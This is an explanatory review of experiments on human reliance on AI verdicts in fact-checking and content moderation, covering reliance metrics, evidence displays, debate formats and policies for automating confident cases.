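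Neither measure shows whether people were right to trust their own judgment over the AI's. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people decide whether hotel reviews were fake, first alone and then with AI advice. Those who saw the advice without an explanation kept a right answer against wrong advice 72% of the time, but switched from a wrong answer to right advice only 30% of the time. They mostly kept their own answers, even though they were right just 55.5% of the time on their own. The researchers had also picked reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them, though its general accuracy was 86%. A deployed model with that error rate would be useless, so these percentages are a poor guide to how people use a good one.

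Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real workflows don't include an independent first judgment, and that asking people for one may make them cling to it. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of doctors' decisions, is consistent with the second concern. It applies a framework of more than a dozen measures to four experiments, with a reported 330 clinicians (the groups described add up to 314) and over 15,000 decisions. In each experiment, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then diagnosed the case again.

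The framework records each decision as three digits, for the first judgment, the AI's answer and the final judgment, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A decision is 100 if the clinician gives up a right diagnosis after seeing the AI's wrong answer, and 101 if the clinician keeps it. RSR is the share of these decisions that are 101. A decision is 011 if the clinician corrects a wrong diagnosis after seeing the AI's right answer, and 010 if the clinician doesn't. RAIR is the share of these that are 011.

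Overall, the final diagnosis matched the AI's 79% of the time, but clinicians changed only 8% of their diagnoses after seeing its answer, so most of the agreement would have existed without the AI. In two of the experiments, final agreement with the AI was nearly the same, at 71% for radiologists reading knee scans and 72% for orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures. But the radiologists had changed only 6% of their diagnoses, compared with 24% for the orthopaedists. AI support halved the orthopaedists' odds of an error and hardly affected the radiologists'. The orthopaedic experiment was very small, with seven people reading twelve images each, so 24% is only about 20 changed diagnoses.

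The clinicians' main problem was relying on the AI too little. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their own answer roughly twice as often as they switched to the AI's, and when they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept it about five times as often. In the cockpit experiments, by contrast, students followed most of the wrong recommendations. But the clinicians had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, and the AI, which was simulated in three of the four experiments, was right only 70–80% of the time. The results don't show what the clinicians would have done if they had seen the AI's answer first.

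Some of the framework's summary figures need careful interpretation. Campagner and colleagues estimate that AI support avoids one error for every 19 knee scans, but they derive this number from an effect size that depends on how much the radiologists differ from one another. A simple count, which would be more useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy the system, shows a much smaller benefit. The radiologists changed 6% of their diagnoses, and about 59% of those changes were for the better and 41% for the worse, a net gain of roughly one correct diagnosis in every 90.

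### The flip rate

On many judgment calls nobody knows the right answer. Two experienced moderators may disagree about whether a bitter joke is harassment, and no later event will settle it. The *flip rate* can still measure how much the model affects such decisions. A coin toss determines which option the model recommends on each item, and the experimenter then compares the outcomes:

flip rate = P(remove, if the model recommends removal) − P(remove, if the model recommends keeping the post)

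Suppose reviewers follow a recommendation to remove with probability *f*₁ and a recommendation to keep with probability *f*₂. The second term in the equation is then 1 − *f*₂, so the flip rate is *f*₁ + *f*₂ − 1, or 2*f* − 1 if *f* is the average of *f*₁ and *f*₂. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a trial with professional analysts in which *f* was 86%, so the flip rate was 72 percentage points.

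The flip rate is lower than *f* because people who have already made up their minds match a coin toss half the time. If the analysts would have made 28% of their decisions the same way regardless of the recommendation, 14% of all decisions would have matched it by chance. The recommendation determined the other 72%, so 86% would have matched in total.

That reading assumes that nobody chooses an option because the model recommended the opposite. Suppose people follow the model on 80% of decisions, defy it on 8% and have fixed opinions on the other 12%. They would still match its recommendation 86% of the time, and the flip rate would still be 72 points, but the recommendation would have determined the outcome of 88% of the decisions. The flip rate is the share of decisions on which people follow the model minus the share on which they defy it. Defiance is probably rare among people who have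 no complaints about the tool, and more common among reviewers who have just caught it making an embarrassing mistake.

For verdicts that are right or wrong, the flip rate is 1 − *c* − *s*, as long as reviewers treat the switched verdicts like ordinary ones. It would be 38% for Reviewer A and 90% for Reviewer B, even though their override rates are identical. A low flip rate doesn't prove competence, because a reviewer who ignored the model and tossed a coin would have a flip rate of zero. The test is also hard to run on live decisions with known answers, because it makes half of the model's verdicts wrong, and reviewers would soon notice and stop trusting the model.

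### Getting the numbers from a working system

Time per item is the easiest evidence to get, since the logs usually contain it. If a reviewer confirms a verdict in three seconds and the two linked pages take a minute to read, the reviewer didn't read them. But an expert may need only a glance to recognize a familiar hoax. Longer times are harder to interpret, because the reviewer may have been reading the pages or answering a text message. If a platform sets a minimum time, reviewers can leave the item open until the time has passed.

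Seeded errors measure *c* directly. About 90 of them are enough to estimate a catch rate of 60% to within ten percentage points. At one seeded error per hundred items, a single reviewer would have to review 9,000 items to encounter 90, so platforms may have to measure a team's average instead. Someone also has to invent plausible errors and make sure that none of them puts a false warning on a real post.

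Invented mistakes are often too easy to catch. The online workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught misspelt numbers far more often than errors of substance, so a platform that planted only misspellings would greatly overrate its reviewers' accuracy. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the invented mistakes, for instance because they appear in old posts, and catch those while missing real ones.

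Reviewers who know that a test is under way may check more carefully. This matters less if the seeding never stops, because the extra care is then part of the ordinary work the platform wants to measure. If a platform announces a test week, the result applies only to that week. Even secret seeding can change behaviour, since a reviewer who keeps finding mistakes has reason to trust the model less.

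A queue of seeded errors also needs items with verdicts known to be right, or reviewers who reject everything will score well. Chen and colleagues had five language models review restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The models caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations on average. But as the accompanying account of how the recommender had checked its work grew more detailed, the share of good recommendations that one model wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%. A test with only planted errors would have missed this. In 98% of the catches, the model's stated reasons named the requirement that the recommendation broke. Human reviewers may behave differently, and the evidence against a bad recommendation was always on the screen, which is often not the case with real mistakes.

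*Blind second review* uses natural errors instead. Another person judges a random sample of items without seeing the model's verdict or the first reviewer's decision. This requires a second full review of each sampled item, and most of the effort is spent on verdicts that were right. With a 95% accurate model, a sample of 1,000 items contains only about 50 wrong verdicts. Checking every override and only a sample of the confirmations takes less work, but the wrong verdicts that the first reviewer missed are among the confirmations, where they are rare. Reviewer A's 950 confirmations contain 20 of them, so a sample of 95 would include about two.

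The second reviewer's mistakes can badly distort the result. If that person is wrong about 5% of the 1,000 items in the example, at random, they would on average correctly identify 47.5 of the model's 50 errors and wrongly report another 47.5. Reviewer A changed 60% of the real errors but only 2.1% of the wrongly reported ones, so A's catch rate would appear to be 31% instead of 60%. A third person can settle the disagreements, at further cost. But if all three people miss the same error as the model, for example because none of them can find the water utility's missing notice, the error is never counted and A's catch rate looks higher than it is.

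A platform can also withhold the AI's verdict on randomly chosen items. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which each clinician received AI advice on all but one randomly chosen case. This let the researchers compare aided and unaided decisions. They also simulated what would have happened if clinicians had always followed the AI. Because clinicians did not have to answer before seeing advice, the method avoids the anchoring that deciding first may cause.

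Suppose that, on items the model gets wrong, reviewers are right 80% of the time when they don't see its verdict and 60% when they do. Seeing the verdict then lowers their accuracy on those items by 20 percentage points. Measuring this drop requires known answers and many items. If the model is 95% accurate, a platform has to withhold about 1,000 verdicts to get 50 wrong ones, and reviewers lose the model's help on the other 950. The comparison can also understate how well reviewers could once do alone, if months of confirming verdicts have left them out of practice.

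## Fact-checking experiments: showing evidence, reasoning or a verdict

A platform that withholds the model's verdict on some items can learn how the verdict screen affects its reviewers, but not which part of the screen causes the effect. The reviewer of the water post saw a label, a confidence figure, a paragraph of reasoning and two links, any of which could have determined the reviewer's decision. Jain and colleagues separated these parts by showing different groups of people different pieces of the same model's output.

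The 1,918 test sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini, then called Bard, gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters trained in fact-verification judged each sentence, and their majority answer counted as correct. In a first round, 475 paid online raters without that training checked the sentences on the web, with no help from the model. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the model. A majority vote of the five or six people who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time, though an appendix to the paper gives 84.7%. Accuracy reached 89.3% when that majority decided the 280 low-confidence sentences and the model decided the rest.

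The next step was to find out what to show people for those 280 sentences. The model was right on about 60% of them, less often than the unaided majority.

### Ten versions of the screen

The researchers divided raters from the same pool into ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group had no AI help. Another saw the model's web searches, with a short snippet from each page it had found. A third also saw what the paper calls *evidence*, a numbered list of word-for-word quotations the model had picked from those results. Six groups saw various combinations of the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last group saw a one-round "debate" of two full outputs, one for and one against the sentence's accuracy. A notice above the AI's material warned that it could be misleading.

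Only the evidence display raised accuracy by a statistically significant amount, from 67.3% for individual raters without help to 73.3%. Jain and colleagues also split the sentences by whether the model's verdict was right. When it was right, people who saw the quoted evidence scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% without help. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

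On sentences the model got right, people who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict together were the most accurate, at 86%. But their overall accuracy was 69.8%, which implies that they were right on only about 45% of the sentences the model got wrong. This display moved people towards the model's verdict by about 15 percentage points when it was right and about 16 points when it was wrong, so they followed the model more often without getting much better at knowing when to follow it. The quotations alone moved people 8 points towards right verdicts and 2.5 points away from wrong ones, as one would expect of decision support.

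It is less clear which part of the display caused the harm. A verdict with a confidence figure also made people significantly worse where the model was wrong. The drops for a verdict alone and for reasoning without a verdict were not significant. But the larger of these was almost the same size as the drop for a verdict with a confidence figure, so the experiment doesn't show that either display is safe.

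The success of the evidence display is a little surprising, because the model had also reached a verdict, which the researchers hid, and could have chosen quotations to fit it. But a model can find the right page and misread it. For example, it might quote a water utility's notice that lead tests "will resume in March" and conclude that the city is still testing. A reviewer who sees only the quotation may realize that tests can't resume unless they have stopped, but might skim the quotation if the model's conclusion were shown too.

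This possibility also exposes a weakness in how the study measures over-reliance. Jain and colleagues classify each sentence by the model's final verdict, but that verdict can be right or wrong whatever the quality of the quotations before it. Researchers would have to grade the quotations separately to find out whether people trust the evidence too much.

Showing raters search results without the selected quotations made little difference to their accuracy, which was 68.7%. The researchers suggest that raters may have ignored the results, but this group spent the longest on each sentence, so they more probably read the results and found little they could use. The benefit came from selecting the few lines relevant to the claim.

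Paying people for accuracy didn't solve the problem either. The researchers offered some groups a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Unaided raters offered the bonus scored 67.1% on the sentences the model got wrong, up from 61.4% without it. Among raters offered the bonus, those who saw the reasoning and verdict still did much worse on those sentences than those who worked unaided. The evidence display no longer gave a significant advantage over working alone when both groups were offered the bonus.

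### Other models, the same trade-off

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found much the same two years earlier with a weaker model. They asked 80 online workers to judge 20 claims each, drawn from a collection that people had written to be hard to verify. Some saw ten paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. Others saw an explanation by ChatGPT, which included its verdict and was right on 78% of the claims. Overall accuracy was 59% with no help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. Judged only on these totals, the explanation is the better choice, since reading it took one minute per claim and reading the passages took two and a half.

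The split by ChatGPT's verdict looks very different:

| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Retrieved passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw its explanation did worse than people who saw only the claim. Showing the passages alongside the explanation did not clearly help, although people who saw both spent as long on each claim as people who saw only the passages. With 16 people per display, each figure in the right-hand column comes from only about 70 judgments, so the true difference could easily be smaller or larger than the gap between 54% and 43%.

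In a 2026 experiment by the Australian research agency CSIRO, 162 people checked answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about conservation research (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, *To Believe or Not To Believe*). About 30% of the answers were plausible falsehoods that the researchers had asked a model to write. One group saw the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw an explanation that they understood to be a second AI's check of the answer.

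People with the explanation accepted 86.5% of the answers, compared with 71.5% for those with the article and 64.7% for those with the paragraphs. Since every answer was either right or wrong, these rates and the accuracy figures imply that the group with the paragraphs caught about 81% of the errors, the group with the article 74%, and the group with the explanation 40%. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly (83% with the paragraphs, 86% with the article and 81% with the explanation), because the group with the explanation wrongly rejected only about 2% of the right answers, compared with about 16% for the group with the paragraphs.

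People in the explanation group put more trust in the AI that had extracted the answers, although they rated the explanations as no more trustworthy than others rated the article or the paragraphs. A second model's endorsement therefore seems to have increased trust in the first. This should worry anyone who plans to have an AI check an AI-written draft and then ask a person to approve both the draft and the check.

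The effect was strongest for answers that summarised several parts of an article. For these, people were more accurate with the full article than with the explanation. They also seemed less accurate with the three paragraphs than with the full article, perhaps because the paragraphs left out something they needed, but this difference was not significant. For a simple fact, such as where a study took place, the display made no significant difference to accuracy.

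*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a different display with a stronger model, GPT-5-mini. On questions where the model was least confident, people saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model's preferred answer was right, and a non-significant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Even with the wrong answers, people did no worse than those working alone. Xu and colleagues call this pattern over-reliance, but it is fairer to say that the display helped people use the model's knowledge and did little to help them catch its mistakes. People also tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was right.

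In another condition, the model broke each question into parts and people answered the parts it was unsure about. This helped with some reading and search tasks, but not with three sets of conversations in which people had to detect deception. Given a chat about gardening, the model produced sub-questions about gardening and none about whether the AI in the chat was behaving suspiciously. The sub-questions led people away from the original question even though the model gave no verdict.

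### When showing the verdict gives better results

None of this means that hiding the verdict always makes decisions more accurate. The reasoning and verdict help on items the model gets right, and a good model gets most items right. Let *p* be the share of items on which the model is right. With the rates from the experiment by Jain and colleagues:

accuracy with evidence = 0.793*p* + 0.640(1 − *p*)

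accuracy with evidence, reasoning and verdict = 0.86*p* + 0.45(1 − *p*)

The two are equal when the model is right about 74% of the time. The same calculation, comparing passages with explanations, gives about 70% for Si and colleagues and 74% for Irons and colleagues. Many deployed models are more accurate than that, so their owners would have a case for showing everything if average accuracy were all that mattered.

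On the same figures from Jain and colleagues, however, people who see the verdict are less accurate than the model once the model is right more than about 76% of the time. The full display is therefore the best option only when the model's accuracy is between 74% and 76%. Below that range, evidence alone gives more accurate decisions, and above it the reviewer makes decisions worse than the model's own, which raises the separate question of whether to automate those cases. The researchers ran into this problem in a later round, when they showed evidence on low-confidence sentences and more of the output on others, and the combination was no better than a single display.

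The range is wider when checking is easy. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, where a short article contained the relevant facts, people with the explanation would have been more accurate than the AI until the AI was right about 95% of the time. These calculations also assume that people's habits stay the same as the model improves. People probably check less when they rarely find a mistake, in which case they would do worse with the full display than the formula predicts.

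A platform may also care more about whether reviewers catch the model's mistakes than about their overall accuracy. If it pays them to catch errors, a display that cuts the catch rate from 81% to 40% defeats the purpose, even if overall accuracy barely changes.

### Evidence one click away

Many products show a verdict and put the evidence behind a link. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested a similar design with 208 online workers and claims from professional fact-checking websites. All participants saw the AI's verdict and how certain it was, and could open two evidence documents without leaving the page. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others an explanation of why the model was more or less certain. All participants had to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

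The explanations did not significantly increase over-reliance. People used a wrong prediction 39% of the time with an explanation of the verdict, 32% with an explanation of the uncertainty and 36% with neither. This result is the best evidence that showing reasoning can be harmless if the sources are easy to open. Almost everyone opened at least some of the evidence, whereas in earlier experiments cited by Warren and colleagues, people followed links to outside pages only 10–28% of the time.

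Explanations did lead people to read less of the evidence, though. Of those without one, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. Reading less made no measurable difference here, but half of the predictions were wrong, so people had plenty of reason to stay alert. They could also choose "do more research" without having to do any, whereas a moderator with a full queue would have to find time for it. Since every group saw the verdict, the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without it.

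*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known experiment on verdicts given without sources. The researchers showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans. These were ordinary readers who could believe or disbelieve a fact-check but not change it. Some saw fact-checks written by people, and others saw answers from ChatGPT 3.5, which had no retrieved evidence to draw on.

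The human fact-checks widened the gap between belief in true headlines and belief in false ones by 18 points. ChatGPT's answers made no significant difference to that gap, even though it labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false. It labelled only three of the 20 true headlines as true and four as false, and gave uncertain answers about the rest. Belief in true headlines fell by nearly 13 points when ChatGPT called them false. Belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when its answer was uncertain, perhaps because readers took the uncertainty as a mild endorsement.

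Current models would recognise far more of the true headlines, so the overall failure is weak evidence about fact-checks today. People may continue to react the same way to an "unsure" answer, which even better models have to give sometimes. But only two false headlines received that answer, so the result could partly depend on those particular stories.

### Arguments on both sides

If a single verdict misleads people, having the AI argue both sides might help. AI safety researchers have proposed debate between models as a way for people to supervise systems more knowledgeable than themselves. The researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to attack.

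In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, debate prevented over-reliance, but raters who saw it were only 64.9% accurate overall, slightly below the unaided group. Debate neither improved accuracy where the model's verdict was right nor reduced it where the verdict was wrong. This format was unlikely to help, because nobody had trained the model to argue for an assigned side, the two sides never answered each other, and raters had to read twice as much text as in the next longest display. They may have stopped reading. The two-sided explanations of Si and colleagues were shorter and reduced over-reliance, but they also made people less accurate where ChatGPT's ordinary explanation was right, because ChatGPT could write a convincing case for a falsehood.

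Debates with several rounds have done better. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after questioning two AI debaters over three rounds. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. When people questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer about half the time, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

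A single adviser arguing one side could be persuasive. People who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when the adviser argued for the wrong one. People who started with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time when the adviser argued for the right one. These percentages are the relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance described earlier. The doctors who committed to a diagnosis before seeing an AI's answer kept their correct judgments far more often, but they had medical expertise, and none of the AI systems they used argued with them for three rounds.

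Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known scientific topics such as mirror life. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. People chose the correct statement from a pair 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. With a single adviser, their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

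The debate group did improve, but it began ten points behind the other group, which left it more room to rise. It ended less than eight points above random guessing. For comparison, the AI model GPT-5.2 chose the right statement about 85% of the time without reading any debate.

The different baselines also help explain why the results differ from those of Jain and colleagues. Their unaided raters had already looked the claim up on the web, whereas the debate experiments compared people's judgments after a debate with their own first impressions. Debate can evidently improve on a first impression, but a fact-checking desk needs to know whether it improves on a web search, which is a harder test.

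### Practice changes the result

Jain and colleagues reported their highest accuracy when they routed low-confidence sentences to people who saw evidence. They collected more ratings with the evidence display so they could take a majority vote, which was right on 84.5% of the 280 low-confidence sentences. Combining these votes with the model's verdicts on the rest brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help.

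Some of that gain probably came from practice. To get enough ratings, the researchers invited everyone who had taken part before, and they compared the results with votes from the first round, when the raters had less experience, a limitation they acknowledge. They also chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, which tends to inflate the result.

Practice improved the raters' accuracy. In a further round of experiments, unaided raters were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. On the low-confidence sentences, evidence no longer made a significant difference, and people who saw the full output with its confidence figure did worse than those with no help (70.0% against 74.1%). Routing scored 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw evidence.

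One explanation is that raters had learned to find the evidence themselves, so the model's output added little beyond its verdict. If so, the best display depends on the rater's experience, and a platform that tests displays on new recruits may choose the wrong one for its staff a year later. The display didn't save time either. In the earlier ten-group experiment, people were slower with every kind of help than when they worked alone.

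These results come from one assistant, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro now several generations old, and from online workers paid by the hour. The later experiments used other models, but they too relied on crowd workers or members of the public. Professional fact-checkers might behave differently. *Show Me the Work* (2025) reports interviews with fact-checkers, who struggled to explain exactly how they reach a verdict but said it rests on evidence. Most said they make the final decision with colleagues and editors, and some disliked one-word labels because these "make reality much simpler than it is".

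Showing quotations without a label would suit that way of working. But professionals are probably also good at finding sources, like the practised raters who gained nothing from the evidence display. Another result may matter more to a newsroom. The full output, with its confidence figure, made these raters less accurate after they had become competent without it.

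## Fact-checking experiments: assisting the checker or automating the case

All of these displays leave the decision to a person. The figures from Jain and colleagues suggest that this is sometimes a mistake, because a reviewer who sees a good model's verdict can end up less accurate than the model. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) presents a way to find these cases and tests it on 3,501 people. The August 2026 revision adds a forecast for a much stronger model.

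### When to automate

In their method, the AI gives each claim a probability *x* of being true. The probability has to be *calibrated*, which means that 80% of the claims rated 0.8 are in fact true. If the AI decides alone, it calls a claim true when *x* is above 0.5 and false when *x* is below 0.5. Its chance of being right is therefore the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*:

accuracy of automation = max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

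Let *V*(*x*) be the chance that a person classifies a claim correctly after seeing the AI's probability, *x*. The person may search the web, ignore the AI, or stop trying when *x* is close to 0 or 1. *V* includes the effects of all this, so the researchers can estimate it by counting right answers at each value of *x*, without a theory of how people think. They then automate a case if max(*x*, 1 − *x*) is greater than *V*(*x*), and otherwise leave it to a person.

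A perfectly rational reviewer would never lose a case under this rule, because someone who knows nothing about a claim can match the AI by copying it, and any knowledge can only help. If people score below the AI at some value of *x*, they are using its probability badly.

The platform also has to choose whether to show the exact probability, a rough version or nothing on the cases it leaves to people. The best choice depends on whether *V* is *convex*, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its curve never passes below the curve.

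Suppose a platform has 42 claims rated 0.24 and 58 rated 0.81, an average of 0.57. The researchers estimate that people are right 73% of the time when they see 0.24 and 79% of the time when they see 0.81. If the platform shows each claim's own rating, people get about 76 of the 100 claims right. If it tells them only that each claim in the batch has a 57% chance of being true, they get 64 right, since *V*(0.57) is 64%. When *V* is convex, replacing the ratings with less precise ones can't improve people's accuracy.

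*V* doesn't have to be convex. If reviewers nearly stop checking whenever the AI is confident, a vaguer signal could keep them checking and lead to better decisions. Agarwal and colleagues cite Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters as an example.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the number they see. People shown 0.5 would have to do equally well whether they see it because the AI has no idea about any claim in the batch or because it is sure that half are true and half are false. This assumption fails if claims that are easy for the AI are also easy for people, since the second batch would then be easier.

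### Five policies

The claims came from FEVEROUS, a database of statements that some annotators wrote from Wikipedia pages and others labelled. About 65% of the statements were true. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without web access. The researchers took the probability that GPT-4o assigned to answering "true" rather than "false" and rescaled it to match the labels. Participants saw the claim, this probability and a link to a Google search, then used a slider to give their own probability that the claim was true. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification and a chance at $20, and they learned the right answer after every claim.

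In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 claims each. They were right 73.5% of the time, and copying the AI would have made them right 73.3% of the time. But they did much better than the AI on some claims and much worse on others. At *x* = 0.5, where the AI could only guess, people were right 62% of the time. When *x* was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they did worse than the AI. They spent about 40% less time on a claim when the AI was certain it was true than when *x* was 0.5.

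A model that is 92% confident the post about the city's water is false gives it an *x* of 0.08. For claims in that range, these participants would have done better to copy the AI.

The estimated curve was convex, so the best policy was to automate claims when the AI's probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69, and to show people the AI's probability for the rest. In the second stage, 2,000 new participants each judged eight claims under each of five policies. The predictions come from the first stage.

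| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy | Human time per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases, show the probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| Automate confident cases, hide the probability on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
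| People decide everything without AI help | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

For the two policies with automation, the observed accuracy combines people's answers with the AI's calculated accuracy on the claims it decided. The time is an average over all claims, with automated ones counted as taking no time.

Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result, although the first stage had tested only one of the five policies. The largest error was for people without AI help, who did better than predicted. This was probably due to the weakness in the assumption about *V*, since the claims the AI was confident about seem to have been slightly easier for people too.

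Automating the cases where the AI was confident raised accuracy by 2.6 points over having people decide every case with the AI's probability shown. It also beat full automation by 1.6 points, so people did better than the AI on the remaining cases. But showing people the AI's probability on those cases added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Their accuracy varied little with the probability shown, from 62% in the middle of the remaining range to between 67% and 69% at its edges.

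A platform that requires a human decision in every case gets more from showing the probability. Showing it raised accuracy by about 3.5 points compared with no help, and a simple three-level signal did as well as the exact figure.

### Overrating one's own information

People who score below the AI's accuracy may be underweighting its probability or overweighting their own information. The participants were overconfident, since 29% of the statements they rated as definitely false were true and 16% of those they rated as definitely true were false.

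Agarwal and colleagues separated the two causes by comparing people's answers with and without the AI's probability. In one version of their model, each source of information changes the odds that a claim is true, and a person gives each source a weight, which acts as an exponent on those odds. If the sources are independent, both weights should be 1. Participants gave the AI a weight of 0.8 and their own information a weight of 1.6.

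Suppose a claim starts out equally likely to be true or false. Taken alone, a participant's search would make it twice as likely to be true as false, and the AI's probability would make it three times as likely to be false as true. If the two are weighted equally, the odds are 3 to 2 that the claim is false. With the participants' weights, the search counts as about 3 to 1 for "true" and the AI's probability as about 2.4 to 1 for "false", so the participant answers "true".

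The researchers estimate that giving the AI's probability its proper weight would raise accuracy by only 0.1 points, while correcting the overconfidence would raise it by 1.7. They did not plan this analysis in advance, and it assumes that everyone combines information in the same way. Radiologists in an earlier study had the opposite problem, giving their own information a weight of 0.87, close to the ideal, and the AI's only 0.26. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. If so, the same screen could need different corrections for volunteers and for professional fact-checkers.

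The drop in effort seems to have mattered less. When the AI was confident that a claim was false, seeing the AI's probability made people's own information 2.7 percentage points less likely to point to the right answer. On other claims the effect was close to zero.

A platform might try to correct for people's habits by exaggerating the AI's confidence, for example by showing 100% whenever the AI's real probability is at least 75%. If people took the exaggerated figures at face value, accuracy would reach 74.7% without any automation. But Agarwal and colleagues calculate that accuracy would fall to 73.3% once people learned what the figures meant, slightly below the 73.5% predicted if the platform showed the real probabilities.

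### How people can rely too much and too little

Jain and colleagues found that people relied too much on a model's reasoning and verdict, whereas Agarwal and colleagues found that people relied too little on a model's probability estimate. Part of this conflict comes from how each team measured reliance. Jain and colleagues compared people with and without the model's help on the items it got wrong. Agarwal and colleagues compared people's accuracy with the model's on all the claims that had a given probability.

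The same reviewer can fail both tests. Suppose an AI is 90% confident on each of 100 claims and wrong on ten of them. Working alone, a reviewer correctly judges 63 of the 90 claims the AI gets right and seven of the ten it gets wrong. With the AI's help, the reviewer correctly judges 80 of the 90 but only four of the ten. The reviewer lost three correct answers by following the AI and rejected ten of the AI's correct answers. The reviewer's total rises from 70 to 84 with the AI's help, but the AI alone gets 90.

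The two results also concern different levels of model confidence. The over-reliance appeared on sentences where the model's confidence was 0.62 or lower, meaning an *x* between about 0.38 and 0.62. In that range, Agarwal and colleagues' participants used the AI's probability well, since a statistical formula that combined their answers with that probability was no more accurate than they were. They did worse than the AI only when its confidence was higher.

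The displays also differed. A participant who sees "60% likely to be true" still has to reach a conclusion, while a rater who sees the label "Accurate" with a confidence of 60% already has one. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, showing the label and confidence together was enough to cause over-reliance.

Jain and colleagues compared their ten displays only on sentences with a confidence of 0.75 or lower, and Agarwal and colleagues never showed any reasoning. So we don't know from these studies whether a persuasive explanation would help people accept the AI's confident and correct answers or mainly make them accept its confident mistakes. The tasks, payments and models also differed, so it is unclear how much of the contrast comes from the display itself.

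### A hundred other experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) makes a broader comparison. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences in standard deviations, as Hedges' *g*. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

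People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). The latter effect was −0.27 when people had to choose from a fixed set of options, as fact-checkers and moderators usually do. The combination beat both when people alone were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Showing explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

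One of the experiments included three tasks that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which would mean that assistance works best for reviewers who already do well without it.

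In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The losses are therefore evidence against asking people to approve everything, but they provide little evidence about dividing the cases between people and AI. The models are also old, but the losses occurred where the AI outperformed people, and newer models are more likely to do that.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think these experiments gave people too little chance to learn. Only ten of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants found out the right answers. When participants got explanations without this feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When they got both explanations and feedback, the combination seemed to do better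 (*g* = 0.30), but that estimate rests on 24 results and its range of uncertainty includes zero.

None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' study got feedback after every claim and still did worse than the AI when it was confident. But they had no explanations to learn from and practised for less than an hour.

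### Stronger models and shared evidence

Agarwal and colleagues also used their 2024 curve to forecast what people would add to GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web search, the newer model correctly classified 86.4% of the 5,000 claims they had it rate. The best policy would still leave 13.9% of the claims to people, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, but it would beat full automation by only 0.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for GPT-4o. Most of the claims left to people would be near the edge of the range, where people and the model are about equally accurate. If people saw the model's probability and decided every case themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

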